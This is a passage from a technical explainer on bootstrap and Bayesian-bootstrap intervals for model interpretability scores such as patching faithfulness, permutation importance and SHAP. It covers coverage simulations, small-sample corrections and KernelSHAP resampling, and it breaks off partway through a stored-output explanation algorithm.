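Here "patched" is the performance of a model in which only the circuit receives the clean input. To estimate faithfulness over a set of prompts, one can average the numerator and the denominator with the same weights and then divide. Averaging the ratios of individual prompts would estimate a different quantity. Suppose the circuit recovers 1.8 out of 2.0 on one prompt and 0.3 out of 0.1 on another. The ratio of the averages is 1.0, while the average of the ratios is 1.95 because the second prompt's denominator is small.

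In permutation importance, each test patient contributes a loss and also supplies a cholesterol value that the shuffle may give to another patient. The *permutation_importance* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, accepts a weight for each patient but applies the weights only when it scores predictions, as Debian's *_permutation_importance.py* shows. The shuffle treats all cholesterol values as equally likely, so an interval computed this way omits the uncertainty about how cholesterol is distributed in the population.

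To include it, let L(i, k) be the loss for patient i after receiving patient k's cholesterol value, and L(i, i) the original loss. For the version of permutation importance that draws replacements from the whole column, the weighted score is

Σ wᵢwₖ · [L(i, k) − L(i, i)] / Σ wᵢwₖ, over all pairs with i ≠ k

With 367 test patients, there are 134,322 such pairs. The analyst computes their losses once, and each replicate is then a weighted sum of those losses. Sanders (2025), in *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models*, justifies weights of this form for data on trade between pairs of countries. Each country gets an exponential random number, and each trade flow is weighted by the product of its two countries' numbers. In one application with 43 countries, the resulting variance was considerably larger than a published figure that treated flows sharing a country as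 independent. Sanders also tried a version that uses whole-number counts instead, so some countries can drop out. With few countries it could be numerically unstable, and it tended to give wider intervals.

For SHAP, the weights go on the background records. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that the SHAP value for savings is the plain mean of the values φ(k), where φ(k) is the contribution of savings when record k is the only comparison. A replicate is the weighted mean Σwₖφ(k). If the analyst has stored the individual φ(k), computing replicates takes almost no time because the φ(k) only need to be reweighted. *The Explanation Game* recommends the usual standard error of the mean instead of the bootstrap to avoid further Shapley computations, but that reason doesn't apply when the φ(k) are stored.

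Software that returns only the final SHAP values has to run again for each replicate. The R package *kernelshap* accepts background weights directly, and its test file, *test weights*, checks that the baseline equals the weighted average over the background data. The baseline has to be updated with each new set of weights, because otherwise the SHAP values would no longer add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline. The interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of background records for this applicant. An interval for an average over many applicants needs a second, independent set of weights for the applicants.

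In all these cases the trained model stays the same. A later section covers putting the weights into the training loss and refitting the model.

### What the credible interval means and assumes

In the patching example, about 96% of replicates exceed 0.2, so the researcher can say that the component's mean effect has about a 96% probability of exceeding 0.2. She could not say this from a confidence interval. The probability is only as reliable as the model and the prior, and Rubin was wary of both. He called the assumptions behind the two bootstraps "somewhat peculiar" and warned against using either method without considering whether its assumptions are reasonable. In his view, neither is a true bootstrap, because both rely on assumptions from outside the data.

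Aitkin recounts that Rubin had two objections. First, the model assumes that the sample contains every value that exists. Second, it treats the probabilities of different values as unrelated except that they must add up to 1, although prompts with scores of 0.30 and 0.31 are presumably about equally common. In its discussion of Aitkin's work, *Beyond objective priors for the Bayesian bootstrap analysis of survey data* quotes Rubin's point that the first objection also applies to the ordinary bootstrap.

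Bååth's software example shows an effect of the first assumption. From the heights of ten American presidents, *bayesboot* gives a mean of 184.5 cm with a standard deviation of 1.18 cm, in line with the formula above. Bååth reports a probability of 0.9998 that the mean height of presidents is above 175.9 cm, the average for American men. Under the model, this probability is exactly 1, because the shortest of the ten is 177 cm tall and no choice of weights can bring the mean below that. The reported figure is lower only because Bååth added one "true" and one "false" to the 4,000 draws.

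The problem is clearer with yes-or-no outcomes. If removing a component changes the model's answer on 3 of 10 prompts, the posterior for the share of prompts affected is a Beta(3, 7) distribution, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.60. If it changes the answer on none of the ten, every replicate is zero, and so are both ends of the interval. With a uniform prior on the share, the same ten prompts would still leave a 5% chance that the share is above 0.24.

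The units must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Prompts from one template violate this if each has its own weight. So does a dataset that includes hard prompts at ten times their natural rate, because the weights then centre on the wrong mix of hard and easy prompts. Aitkin extends the method to stratified samples by giving each stratum its own multinomial model. With prompts, one would draw weights separately within the hard and easy groups, then combine the two results according to the groups' known shares.

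Several statisticians have defended the method despite its odd prior. Lo (1987), in *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap*, justified it for large samples, with intervals for means, variances and whole distributions. Hjort showed that five methods give the same interval to a first approximation as n grows: the classical normal formula, Efron's bootstrap, Rubin's bootstrap, an exact Bayesian analysis with a fixed Dirichlet process prior, and Hjort's own bootstrap. These results apply to smooth statistics and answer Rubin's objection for large samples, where any fixed prior loses its influence. They help little with ten prompts, where a prior guess given the weight of only two prompts moved the centre by more than half a standard deviation.

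Hjort's own bootstrap is meant for such cases because it lets the analyst include prior information. Each replicate is a sample of n + a values, and each value comes from the prior guess with probability a/(n + a) and from the data otherwise. For the researcher with ten scores and a guess worth two prompts, a replicate has twelve values, and on average two of them come from the guess. These can lie anywhere the guess allows, including outside the range of the ten scores. If m earlier measurements from the same source exist, Hjort suggests setting a = m and using a smoothed version of them as the guess. If the earlier data may come from a different distribution, as with scores from a pilot run on an older version of the model, a should be smaller the more they disagree with the new data.

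With a = 0, Hjort's procedure is exactly Efron's bootstrap. Reading an ordinary bootstrap histogram as a posterior distribution is formally an error, but Hjort concludes that the reading is approximately right. The histogram has the same centre as the posterior and nearly the same variance, but only about half the skewness, which matters most in small samples with a long tail.

Aitkin defends Rubin's prior with simulations on family incomes, in which a prior that gave some weight to unobserved values between the sample's minimum and maximum produced no better coverage. This is fair evidence against filling the gaps between observations, though doing so barely affects a mean anyway. It does not address values beyond the observed range, such as a very large effect of the component on a rare kind of prompt.

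### Samples from a fixed benchmark

So far the prompts have come from an unlimited source. Suppose instead that a researcher wants the mean score on a particular benchmark of N prompts, but patches only a random n of them to save computation. The n known scores are part of that mean, so only the other N − n scores are uncertain. *A Bayesian Bootstrap for a Finite Population* (Lo, 1988) introduced a version of the method for this case and showed that it agrees, to a first approximation, with the corresponding frequentist bootstrap.

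The finite-population version uses the same Pólya urn but stops after N − n draws. *The Polya posterior*, an article from Statistics Canada, describes it with two urns, one for the units already seen and one for the rest. Each step draws a ball from each urn, gives the unseen unit the seen unit's value, and puts both balls in the first urn. Suppose a benchmark has 12 prompts and the researcher has scored ten, with a total of 4.0. If the draws for the other two are 0.9 and 0.3, the replicate is 5.2/12 = 0.43. Aitkin gives a quicker method for large N, which draws Dirichlet weights as before, uses them as probabilities to draw all N − n missing values at once, and averages these together with the n known values.

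For a mean, the variance of the replicates is

(1 − n/N) · V/(n + 1)

The first factor is the finite population correction familiar from survey sampling. For the ten patching scores it has these effects:

| Size of the benchmark, N | Share scored | Standard deviation of replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.113 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.107 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.098 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.080 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

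The correction is small unless the researcher has scored a large share of the benchmark. It shortens the interval by about 3% in Aitkin's income data, with 40 families out of 648, and by 11% with 200 prompts out of 1,000.

The standard deviation in the last row is zero because the researcher has scored every prompt and so knows the benchmark average exactly for this model and patching procedure. If the claim extends to similar prompts outside the benchmark, the benchmark is itself a sample, and the first row applies even when every prompt has a score. The finite version also assumes that the scored prompts were chosen at random. If the researcher took the first 200 from a file sorted by topic, the urn would fill in the remaining topics with copies of scores from the first few topics.

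## How the two bootstraps compare in small samples

For the ten patching scores, the standard error is 0.118 from the ordinary bootstrap and 0.113 from the Bayesian bootstrap. The Bayesian standard error is smaller because the Bayesian weights vary slightly less. The variance of a weight is (n − 1)/n³ in the ordinary bootstrap and (n − 1)/(n²(n + 1)) in the Bayesian, which is n/(n + 1) times as large. With ten prompts, the standard deviation of a weight is 0.095 in the ordinary bootstrap and 0.090 in the Bayesian. With a thousand prompts, the two standard deviations differ by 0.05%.

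The larger difference is that only the ordinary bootstrap leaves units out. An ordinary draw omits a given unit with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 35% for ten units and approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. A Bayesian replicate gives every unit some weight, although with ten units about 9% of the weights are less than a tenth of the average.

### When an ordinary draw loses a subgroup

Leaving some units out of a draw does no harm when the estimate is a mean, but it causes problems when the estimate depends on a few particular units. Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts, three of them in French, and wants the difference between a component's mean scores on French and English prompts. An ordinary bootstrap draw contains no French prompt with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%, so the difference is undefined in about 450 of 10,000 replicates. In large samples, a subgroup of k units is missing from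 a share e^(−k) of the draws, which is 37% for one unit, 14% for two and 0.7% for five.

Partial losses are harder to notice. Hesterberg describes a regression with a categorical variable that has only five observations at one level. If a draw omits all five, the software cannot estimate that level's coefficient. If the draw includes just one or two, the software returns a very noisy estimate without warning. In a large dataset, the second case is much more common, occurring in about 12% of draws.

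*Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary bootstrap weights with Dirichlet weights on data with few failures. In one example, 6 of 1,703 aircraft engines had failed, and the estimated parameter describes how the failure rate changes with age. About 1.7% of ordinary bootstrap draws contain at most one failure, and the fit can break down on these draws. The 95% interval was 1.0 to 6.5 with the ordinary bootstrap and 1.2 to 4.4 with Dirichlet weights. In a second example, with three failures in 1,940 rocket launches, the interval for the same parameter was 1 to 10,000 with the ordinary bootstrap and 2.8 to 22.9 with Dirichlet weights.

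A regression with many coefficients can fail under the ordinary bootstrap even without a rare subgroup. One experiment in the same paper had 32 runs. An ordinary bootstrap draw contains only about 20 distinct runs, so a model with 25 coefficients almost never has a unique solution. Dirichlet weights keep all 32 runs, so any model the full data can identify still has a unique solution. Some SHAP software fits regressions with this problem, as the next section discusses.

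These examples are good evidence that continuous weights prevent failed fits, but weaker evidence about the intervals, because Gotwalt and colleagues judged those by engineering experience and by comparison with likelihood-based intervals, not by coverage. A simpler remedy for the researcher with three French prompts is to draw the French and English prompts separately, so that every replicate has three French prompts.

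### Why both intervals are too narrow

The two methods agree in large samples for smooth statistics, as Lo and Hjort showed. In small samples, they share a defect that is larger than the difference between them. The table compares several 95% intervals for the mean of the ten scores. All except the Student's t interval use normal quantiles. The last column gives each method's coverage for ten normally distributed scores, calculated from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

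| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Coverage for normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t | 0.125 | 0.118 to 0.682 | 95.0% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.118 | 0.168 to 0.632 | 90.4% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 0.113 | 0.179 to 0.621 | 89.0% |
| Ordinary bootstrap, nine draws | 0.125 | 0.156 to 0.644 | 91.8% |
| Dirichlet weights, concentration 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.156 to 0.644 | 91.8% |
| Dirichlet weights, concentration 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.101 to 0.699 | 96.0% |

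Two things make the bootstrap intervals too short. The first is the variance, which is V/n for the ordinary bootstrap and V/(n + 1) for the Bayesian, compared with a textbook value of V/(n − 1). (V is again the average squared deviation, 0.14.)

Drawing n − 1 units instead of n corrects the ordinary bootstrap's variance. A mean of m independent draws from the sample has variance V/m, so nine draws give 0.14/9, which is the textbook value. Hesterberg's bootknife makes the same correction by leaving out one unit at random and then drawing n units from the rest.

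For the Bayesian bootstrap, the repair is to replace every 1 in Rubin's Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution by another number α, the concentration. The average weight stays the same, but the variance of a weight changes to (n − 1)/(n²(nα + 1)), and the variance of the weighted mean becomes

Var(θ̂*) = V/(nα + 1)

A smaller α makes the weights more uneven. Setting nα + 1 equal to n − 1 gives

α = (n − 2)/n

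which is 0.8 for ten prompts. To draw such weights, one replaces the exponential random numbers with gamma random numbers of shape 0.8. The cost is that the replicates are no longer draws from Rubin's posterior, since each prompt now counts as only 0.8 of an observation.

The correction matters most in stratified samples, because the shortfall depends on the size of each stratum, not the total sample size. Hesterberg taught a course for the U.K. Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with two subjects in each stratum. The ordinary bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), or 0.71, and the Bayesian bootstrap standard error by a factor of √(1/3), or 0.58. Prompts grouped in matched pairs would have the same problem. The formula for α gives zero when n is 2, so the analyst has to draw one unit from each pair instead.

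Neither repair deals with the second cause, which is that the standard error is itself an estimate. In some samples of ten it is far too small, and Student's t interval allows for this by using a multiplier of 2.262 instead of 1.96. The corrected intervals in the table still use 1.96, so they are about 13% shorter than the t interval.

Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval corrects for small samples by taking more extreme percentiles of the replicates. For ten units, it uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles for the ordinary bootstrap and the 0.62nd and 99.38th for the Bayesian bootstrap. These percentiles correct for both the variance and the multiplier. The adjustment assumes roughly normal replicates, but it also helped with skewed data in Hesterberg's simulations. The studentized interval instead estimates the multiplier from the data.

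### Coverage in simulated skewed data

Lopes and colleagues tested both bootstraps on data from a log-normal distribution with a skewness of about 2.3, slightly more than that of an exponential distribution. At each of four sample sizes they generated 1,000 datasets, drew 5,000 replicates per dataset and checked whether the 95% percentile interval contained the true mean. These are the coverage figures, with the average width of the intervals in brackets:

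| Method | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 88.7% (1.05) | 93.7% (0.70) | 92.4% (0.36) | 92.9% (0.16) |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 87.8% (1.03) | 92.9% (0.69) | 92.3% (0.36) | 92.8% (0.16) |
| Concentration 1/2 | 96.5% (1.43) | 98.8% (0.97) | 99.6% (0.50) | 98.9% (0.23) |
| Pólya urn stopped after n draws | 74.5% (0.73) | 80.2% (0.49) | 81.5% (0.25) | 81.2% (0.11) |

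For statistics other than the median, the Bayesian bootstrap's coverage is never higher than the ordinary bootstrap's, but the gap is less than a percentage point. For the median at n = 20, the Bayesian bootstrap has higher coverage (95.7% versus 93.6%), and its intervals are 14% wider. At n = 50, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage is again slightly higher.

Lopes and colleagues explain the last two rows of the table with a formula. Let ρ be the variance of a method's replicates divided by the variance of the Bayesian bootstrap's replicates. The method's interval is then √ρ times as wide. If the estimate's error is normal and the Bayesian bootstrap has the right variance, the interval contains the target whenever the error is less than z√ρ standard errors, where z is 1.96. The coverage is therefore

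C(ρ) = 2Φ(z√ρ) − 1

With concentration α, ρ is (n + 1)/(nα + 1), which approaches 1/α as n grows. A concentration of 1/2 therefore doubles the variance in large samples, and the predicted coverage is 99.4%. Stopping the Pólya urn after n draws lowers the variance because it treats the target as the mean of a finite population of 2n units, half of them already observed. In that case ρ is 1/2 and the predicted coverage is 83.4%. Both predictions are close to the simulated figures for large n.

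At n = 20, ρ is 21/11 and the formula predicts 99.3% coverage, compared with 96.5% in the simulation. The simulated figure is lower because the Bayesian bootstrap itself covers the mean only 87.8% of the time at that sample size, not the 95% the formula assumes. So concentration 1/2 comes near 95% only because its inflated variance offsets the errors of a small skewed sample. As n grows, those errors shrink but the variance stays inflated, leaving intervals about 40% too wide at n = 1,000. Concentration 1/2 could serve as a deliberately cautious choice for ten or twenty prompts, but a t multiplier has a better rationale, and its effect fades in larger samples.

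It is unclear why both bootstraps still have only 93% coverage at n = 1,000. Lopes and colleagues attribute the missing two points to skewness. Hesterberg's approximations for the mean imply that, with this skewness and 1,000 observations, an ordinary percentile interval lies wholly below the target in 2.9% of samples and wholly above it in 2.1%. Skewness therefore shifts misses from one end of the interval to the other, but the total is still 5.0% and the two-sided coverage is still 95%.

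The error that remains after this cancellation is proportional to 1/n. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) gives that rate for the two-sided basic interval, and the percentile interval shares it. A shortfall of 6.3 points at n = 20 should then fall to about 0.6 points at n = 200 and 0.1 at n = 1,000. The log-normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.30, so an exact normal interval for 1,000 observations would have a width of 0.161. The simulation produced intervals of that width, so they are not too short.

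Chance could explain the 92.9% coverage, but it is an unlikely explanation. If the true coverage were 95%, a simulation with 1,000 datasets would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so 92.9% is three standard errors too low. The agreement between the two bootstraps adds little evidence, because both were almost certainly applied to the same datasets. (Lopes and colleagues describe the datasets as independent, but five nearly equivalent methods came within 0.3 points of one another at n = 1,000, which would rarely happen with independent datasets.) The draft may also contain a clerical error, because its text gives the stopped urn's coverage as 80.2% to 84.1% over all four sample sizes, while its table has 74.5% at n = 20. Rerunning the simulation with 20,000 datasets would cut the standard error to 0.15 points and probably show whether the low coverage is real. Until then, the 93%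 is poor evidence that bootstrap intervals for a mean stay too short in large samples.

### Is the Bayesian bootstrap more reliable?

Many users believe the Bayesian bootstrap is better for small samples. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Bootstrap based Gaussian Copula Model for Mixed Data*, describe it as "known to provide more reliable uncertainty quantification" in that setting. *Dolutegravir Resistance in Mozambique*, a clinical study of HIV patients that uses the method, cites small samples as a reason to prefer Bayesian methods in general.

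Kim and colleagues cite one source for the claim. Mostofian and Zuckerman (2018), in *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data*, wanted error bars for the average rate at which a simulated protein folds. They had 15 estimates for one protein and 13 for another, spread over 20 or more orders of magnitude, so a few large values determined each average. To compare the methods they also drew 1,000 samples of ten from each of several known distributions. The 95% percentile intervals had these coverages:

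| Distribution | Ordinary bootstrap | Bayesian bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Exponential | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, over 5 orders of magnitude | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, over 20 orders of magnitude | 44.2% | 44.3% |

The coverages are practically equal, and the first row is close to the 90.4% and 89.0% calculated above for normal data. When Mostofian and Zuckerman call the Bayesian intervals more reliable, they mean that the intervals are much shorter on a logarithmic scale and have about the same coverage.

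Their example of five observations, four zeros and a one, shows where the difference comes from. An ordinary bootstrap resample misses the one with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the lower limit of the percentile interval is zero. In the Bayesian bootstrap the one always keeps some weight, and the lower limit is 0.006. The upper limits are 0.600 and 0.602. The difference between 0 and 0.006 is large on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't matter for judging whether a component's mean effect is nearer to 0.1 or 0.5, and attribution scores that can be negative have no logarithmic scale.

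In the protein data, the shorter Bayesian intervals also covered the true mean less often, roughly 60% of the time compared with 66% for the ordinary bootstrap. Both methods gave intervals wholly below the true mean about a third of the time, but the Bayesian intervals were wholly above it in another 7% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary ones.

Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on how far the Bayesian bootstrap's distribution can be from the true one at any finite n, measured by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This gap cannot exceed 1, yet with ten observations the bound still allows a 23% probability that it does, so the bound is no help for samples this small.

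Skewness gives the Bayesian bootstrap a modest theoretical advantage. Its replicates are about twice as skewed as the ordinary bootstrap's, so its percentile interval makes about two thirds of the adjustment that a skewed mean requires, compared with one third for the ordinary bootstrap. Its misses should therefore be more evenly split between the two ends. For the log-normal data with n = 200, the same approximations give misses of 3.4% and 1.6% at the two ends for the ordinary bootstrap, and 3.0% and 2.0% for the Bayesian. At n = 10, the Bayesian bootstrap's smaller variance seems to cancel the gain. With exponential data, Mostofian and Zuckerman found that both kinds of interval were too low in about 12% of samples.

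For a plain mean in small samples, the t interval is usually better than either bootstrap. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared t intervals with percentile, basic and BCa intervals on nine measures of how well software outlines structures in medical images. With ten images, the t interval had significantly better coverage in every comparison. For exponential data, Hesterberg finds the t interval more accurate than the percentile interval up to about 34 observations. He considers the common practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones backward.

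Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether removing a component changes the model's answer, need a different fix because a small sample may contain only one of the two outcomes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coverage of ordinary bootstrap intervals for a classifier's accuracy was erratic and often below 95% when the accuracy was at least 80% and n was below 50. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and accuracy tested. This also works for the Bayesian bootstrap, where it produces exactly the posterior from a uniform prior on the share of successes. If the answer changes on none of ten prompts, the Bayesian bootstrap interval becomes 0.002 to 0.285 instead of a single point at zero.

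In work on trade data with few countries, Sanders notes that Bayesian bootstrap replicates have a Bayesian interpretation at any n, whereas their frequentist validity is asymptotic. The 95% probability attached to the interval for the ten scores therefore depends on Rubin's model and prior but not on any large-sample approximation. This probability is easy to mistake for coverage, which is not exact for either method.

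A Bayesian interval with a proper prior has exact coverage on average over populations drawn from that prior. This guarantee doesn't help here, because priors close to Rubin's generate populations in which nearly all scores are the same, and a sample of ten different scores already rules those out.

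## Intervals when the model is held fixed

An attribution score for one trained model can contain error from randomly sampling feature subsets (usually called coalitions), background records and, if the score is an average over many inputs, the inputs themselves.

Enough computation eliminates the coalition error. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, and software that evaluates all of them gets the exact SHAP values for the chosen background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more consistent SHAP values and rankings, and suggested that users consider the whole training set. Using the whole set removes the background error if the target is an average over that set, but some error remains if the target is a population average, because the training set is itself a sample. Only more inputs reduce the error from the choice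 of inputs, so extra computation does not help once the analyst has scored every applicant on file.

### Bootstrapping KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the best-known approximation, estimates all of an applicant's SHAP values in one regression. Each observation in the regression is a coalition, coded as a list z of d zeros and ones. Its value v(z) is the average prediction when the features marked 1 have the applicant's values and the others come from the background. The regression fits

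v(z) ≈ v(0) + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d·z_d

with the constraint that the coefficients add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average background prediction. A coalition of s features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. Normally the software draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits an unweighted regression. With 16 features, the 32 coalitions that contain one feature or all but one make up 32% of the draws, while the 12,870 coalitions of eight features make up 4%.

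*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) describes the bootstrap for this regression. Each replicate draws M coalitions with replacement from the M sampled, reuses their values v(z), and refits the regression, so the model does not have to be run again. The spread of the replicates reflects the error from sampling coalitions, but if every coalition uses the same 100 background records, it omits the error from those records.

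Many programs draw each coalition together with its complement, the set of all features not in the coalition. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that this cut the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy about ninefold on average. When coalitions are drawn in pairs, the bootstrap should resample whole pairs, for the same reason that it resamples whole templates of prompts.

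Goldwasser and Hooker compared the bootstrap with two methods that need less computation. Covert and Lee's method splits the coalitions into small groups, fits a regression in each, and scales down the variance between groups. Its variance estimates were occasionally far off, perhaps because splitting 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups leaves only 50 for a regression with 20 or more features. The other method, a least-squares formula, gave roughly the same variances as the bootstrap, and they preferred it because it was somewhat faster.

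That agreement may not hold in general. The formula includes only the noise in each v(z), so it leaves out the variance from sampling coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that this sampling adds little because KernelSHAP has little bias, but even an unbiased estimate can vary a great deal. If the values were exact, the formula would give a variance of zero, although a different sample of coalitions would usually give different coefficients. The two methods probably agreed because each value was an average over only ten background draws, which made its noise large. The bootstrap is the safer choice because it accounts for both the noise in the values and the sampling of coalitions.

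### Coalitions drawn without replacement

Drawing the same coalition twice adds no information, so drawing without replacement can be more efficient. The ordinary bootstrap is then wrong in principle. For example, when the software has evaluated every coalition, the SHAP values have no error from sampling coalitions, yet the bootstrap replicates would still vary because each would omit some coalitions and repeat others.

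In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) takes the correction from survey sampling. If the software has drawn n of the N coalitions of a given size, the number of times each drawn coalition appears in a replicate should have mean 1 and variance 1 − n/N. In the ordinary bootstrap, that variance is close to 1 whatever N is.

Aanes's symmetric bootstrap achieves the right variance by leaving out n(1 − n/N)/2 of the n sampled coalitions, including the same number twice, and including the rest once. With 20 coalitions sampled out of 40, each replicate leaves out five, doubles five and keeps ten once. With all 40 sampled, each replicate is identical to the original sample, so the spread is zero. Antal and Tillé's doubled half bootstrap (2014) keeps each coalition once with probability n/N, then doubles a random half of the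 others and drops the rest, so the number kept once varies between replicates.

Aanes tested both methods on a linear model of life expectancy, along with the ordinary bootstrap in *shapr*, an R package for SHAP values. The benchmark was the actual spread of results over 300 runs, each with fresh coalitions.

| Bootstrap | 5 features, 14 coalitions | 16 features, 400 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*shapr*) | Slightly conservative (standard deviations too large) | Too small for most features |
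| Doubled half | Poor | Accurate |
| Symmetric | Slightly liberal (standard deviations too small) | Accurate |

In the small study, replicates failed when the resampled regression was rank-deficient, meaning it had no unique solution. On average, 50 of 300 replicates failed with the doubled half bootstrap and about 16 of 300 with the symmetric one. Pairing makes such failures more likely because a coalition and its complement together add only one independent equation. The empty and full coalitions determine two of the regression's six coefficients, so a replicate needs at least four different pairs out of the original seven to determine the rest.

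The finite number of coalitions could explain why the ordinary bootstrap was conservative in the small study, but it cannot explain the larger study, where ignoring the correction should, if anything, make the standard deviations too large. The cause is unclear, and results from one dataset with a linear model are not enough to rank the methods. The small study is also artificial, since with five features one can evaluate all 32 coalitions.

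Continuous weights would avoid the failed regressions, as they did in the engineering examples of the previous section. Dirichlet weights can also have the variance that Aanes requires. For n coalitions out of N, the concentration would be

α = [(n − 1)/(1 − n/N) − 1] / n

which is 1.85 for 20 out of 40. Weights with this concentration, scaled to average 1, also have the right covariances, and no coalition ever drops out. Whether they work better in practice would take a simulation like Aanes's to establish.

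### When a standard error is enough

Because a SHAP value is the mean of the single-record values φ(k), its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records. *The Explanation Game* extends this to cover coalition error. For each background record, the method draws a new random ordering of the features, switches them to the applicant's values in that order, and measures how much the prediction changes when savings switches. This change is a noisy but unbiased estimate of φ(k). The standard deviation of these estimates across records includes both the differences between records and the noise from the orderings. If all records shared the same few orderings, the formula would miss the error from choosing those orderings.

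The paper's example is a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 background records, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of −10 and a 95% interval of −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first interval implies that the φ(k) had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, which is why 100 records were too few. This spread also makes a mean near zero a poor summary here. The hour had the largest absolute φ(k) of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons.

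For a plain mean over several hundred records, this standard error makes the bootstrap unnecessary. The bootstrap is still useful for KernelSHAP, whose output is a regression coefficient, and for medians and ratios. It can also help when a few very large φ(k) dominate the mean, although no method is reliable if the sample contains only one or two of them.

The same formula works for averages over inputs, provided that the score on each input is unbiased. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) measures how much knowing a feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output, averaged over coalitions. Features outside a coalition get random values drawn conditional on the known ones. The model's average output over B such draws estimates the prediction, but its squared error is biased upward by the variance of the output for a single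 draw divided by B.

In Gnasso's simulation, the model is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with independent standard normal features, and the true importance of x₁ is 4. With B = 20 draws, the bias in its estimate would be 4/20 = 0.2, while the standard error with 500 inputs is about 0.28. With 5,000 inputs, the standard error would fall to 0.09 but the bias would stay at 0.2, so more inputs would make the coverage worse. More draws shrink the bias. Gnasso removes it by splitting the draws into two halves, computing the prediction error from each half, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one.

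With this correction and 500 inputs, the 95% intervals covered the targets in 91% to 96% of 100 simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix this. The standard error was too small because it does not fully account for the difficulty of estimating how such similar features depend on each other. Gnasso suggests using a bootstrap variance in such cases, or scoring the two features as a group.

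### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

An earlier approach gets intervals from a formula, without resampling. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) perturbs an input many times and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to perturbations close to the original. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turn this regression and KernelSHAP's into Bayesian ones, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Their model for the output y of a perturbation z is

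y = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d·z_d + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

and π(z) is the perturbation's weight. The coefficients have a normal prior and σ² a scaled inverse chi-squared prior. These choices make the posterior available in closed form, with the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP estimate at its centre.

Both methods keep the weights π(z) fixed and get their uncertainty from assuming that ε is normal noise, so neither uses the Bayesian bootstrap, despite their names. Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap would multiply each π(z) by a random draw from an exponential distribution, refit the regression, and repeat, without assuming normal noise. That assumption is questionable because a trained model usually gives the same output for the same input. The term ε is then the part of the model's behaviour that a linear function cannot fit, and it may have a systematic pattern.

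The intervals nevertheless performed fairly well. Slack and colleagues computed 95% credible intervals from 100 perturbations and checked whether they contained the coefficients estimated from 10,000 perturbations. Across two tabular datasets and eleven image classes, the intervals contained these coefficients 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. These figures measure how well the intervals predict the result of a longer computation, not whether a linear model describes the prediction well.

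The closed form also gives the number of further perturbations needed, which is

G = 4s² · (1.96/h)² / π̄ − S

where S is the number already used, s² the average weighted squared error of the fit, π̄ the average weight, and h the desired distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. (Slack and colleagues call h the width, but their algebra makes it half the width.) With s² = 0.01 and weights of 1, an interval of ±0.01 takes about 1,540 perturbations in total. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a single default number for all inputs would be wasteful for some and inadequate for others.

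### Explaining a model from stored outputs

All these methods run the model on new inputs. An outside auditor may have only a fixed file of inputs and outputs, and then computing longer cannot remove even the error from the choice of queries. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, propose an algorithm for this case:

1. Find the m stored inputs closest to the one that needs explaining.
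2. Fit a polynomial, usually quadratic, to their outputs. The attribution score of a feature is the slope of the polynomial at the input, or the change in its value when the feature changes by a set amount.
3. Draw a random subset containing a share c of the m inputs, refit the polynomial, and record the scores.
4. Repeat step 3 about 1,000 times and take the percentile interval.

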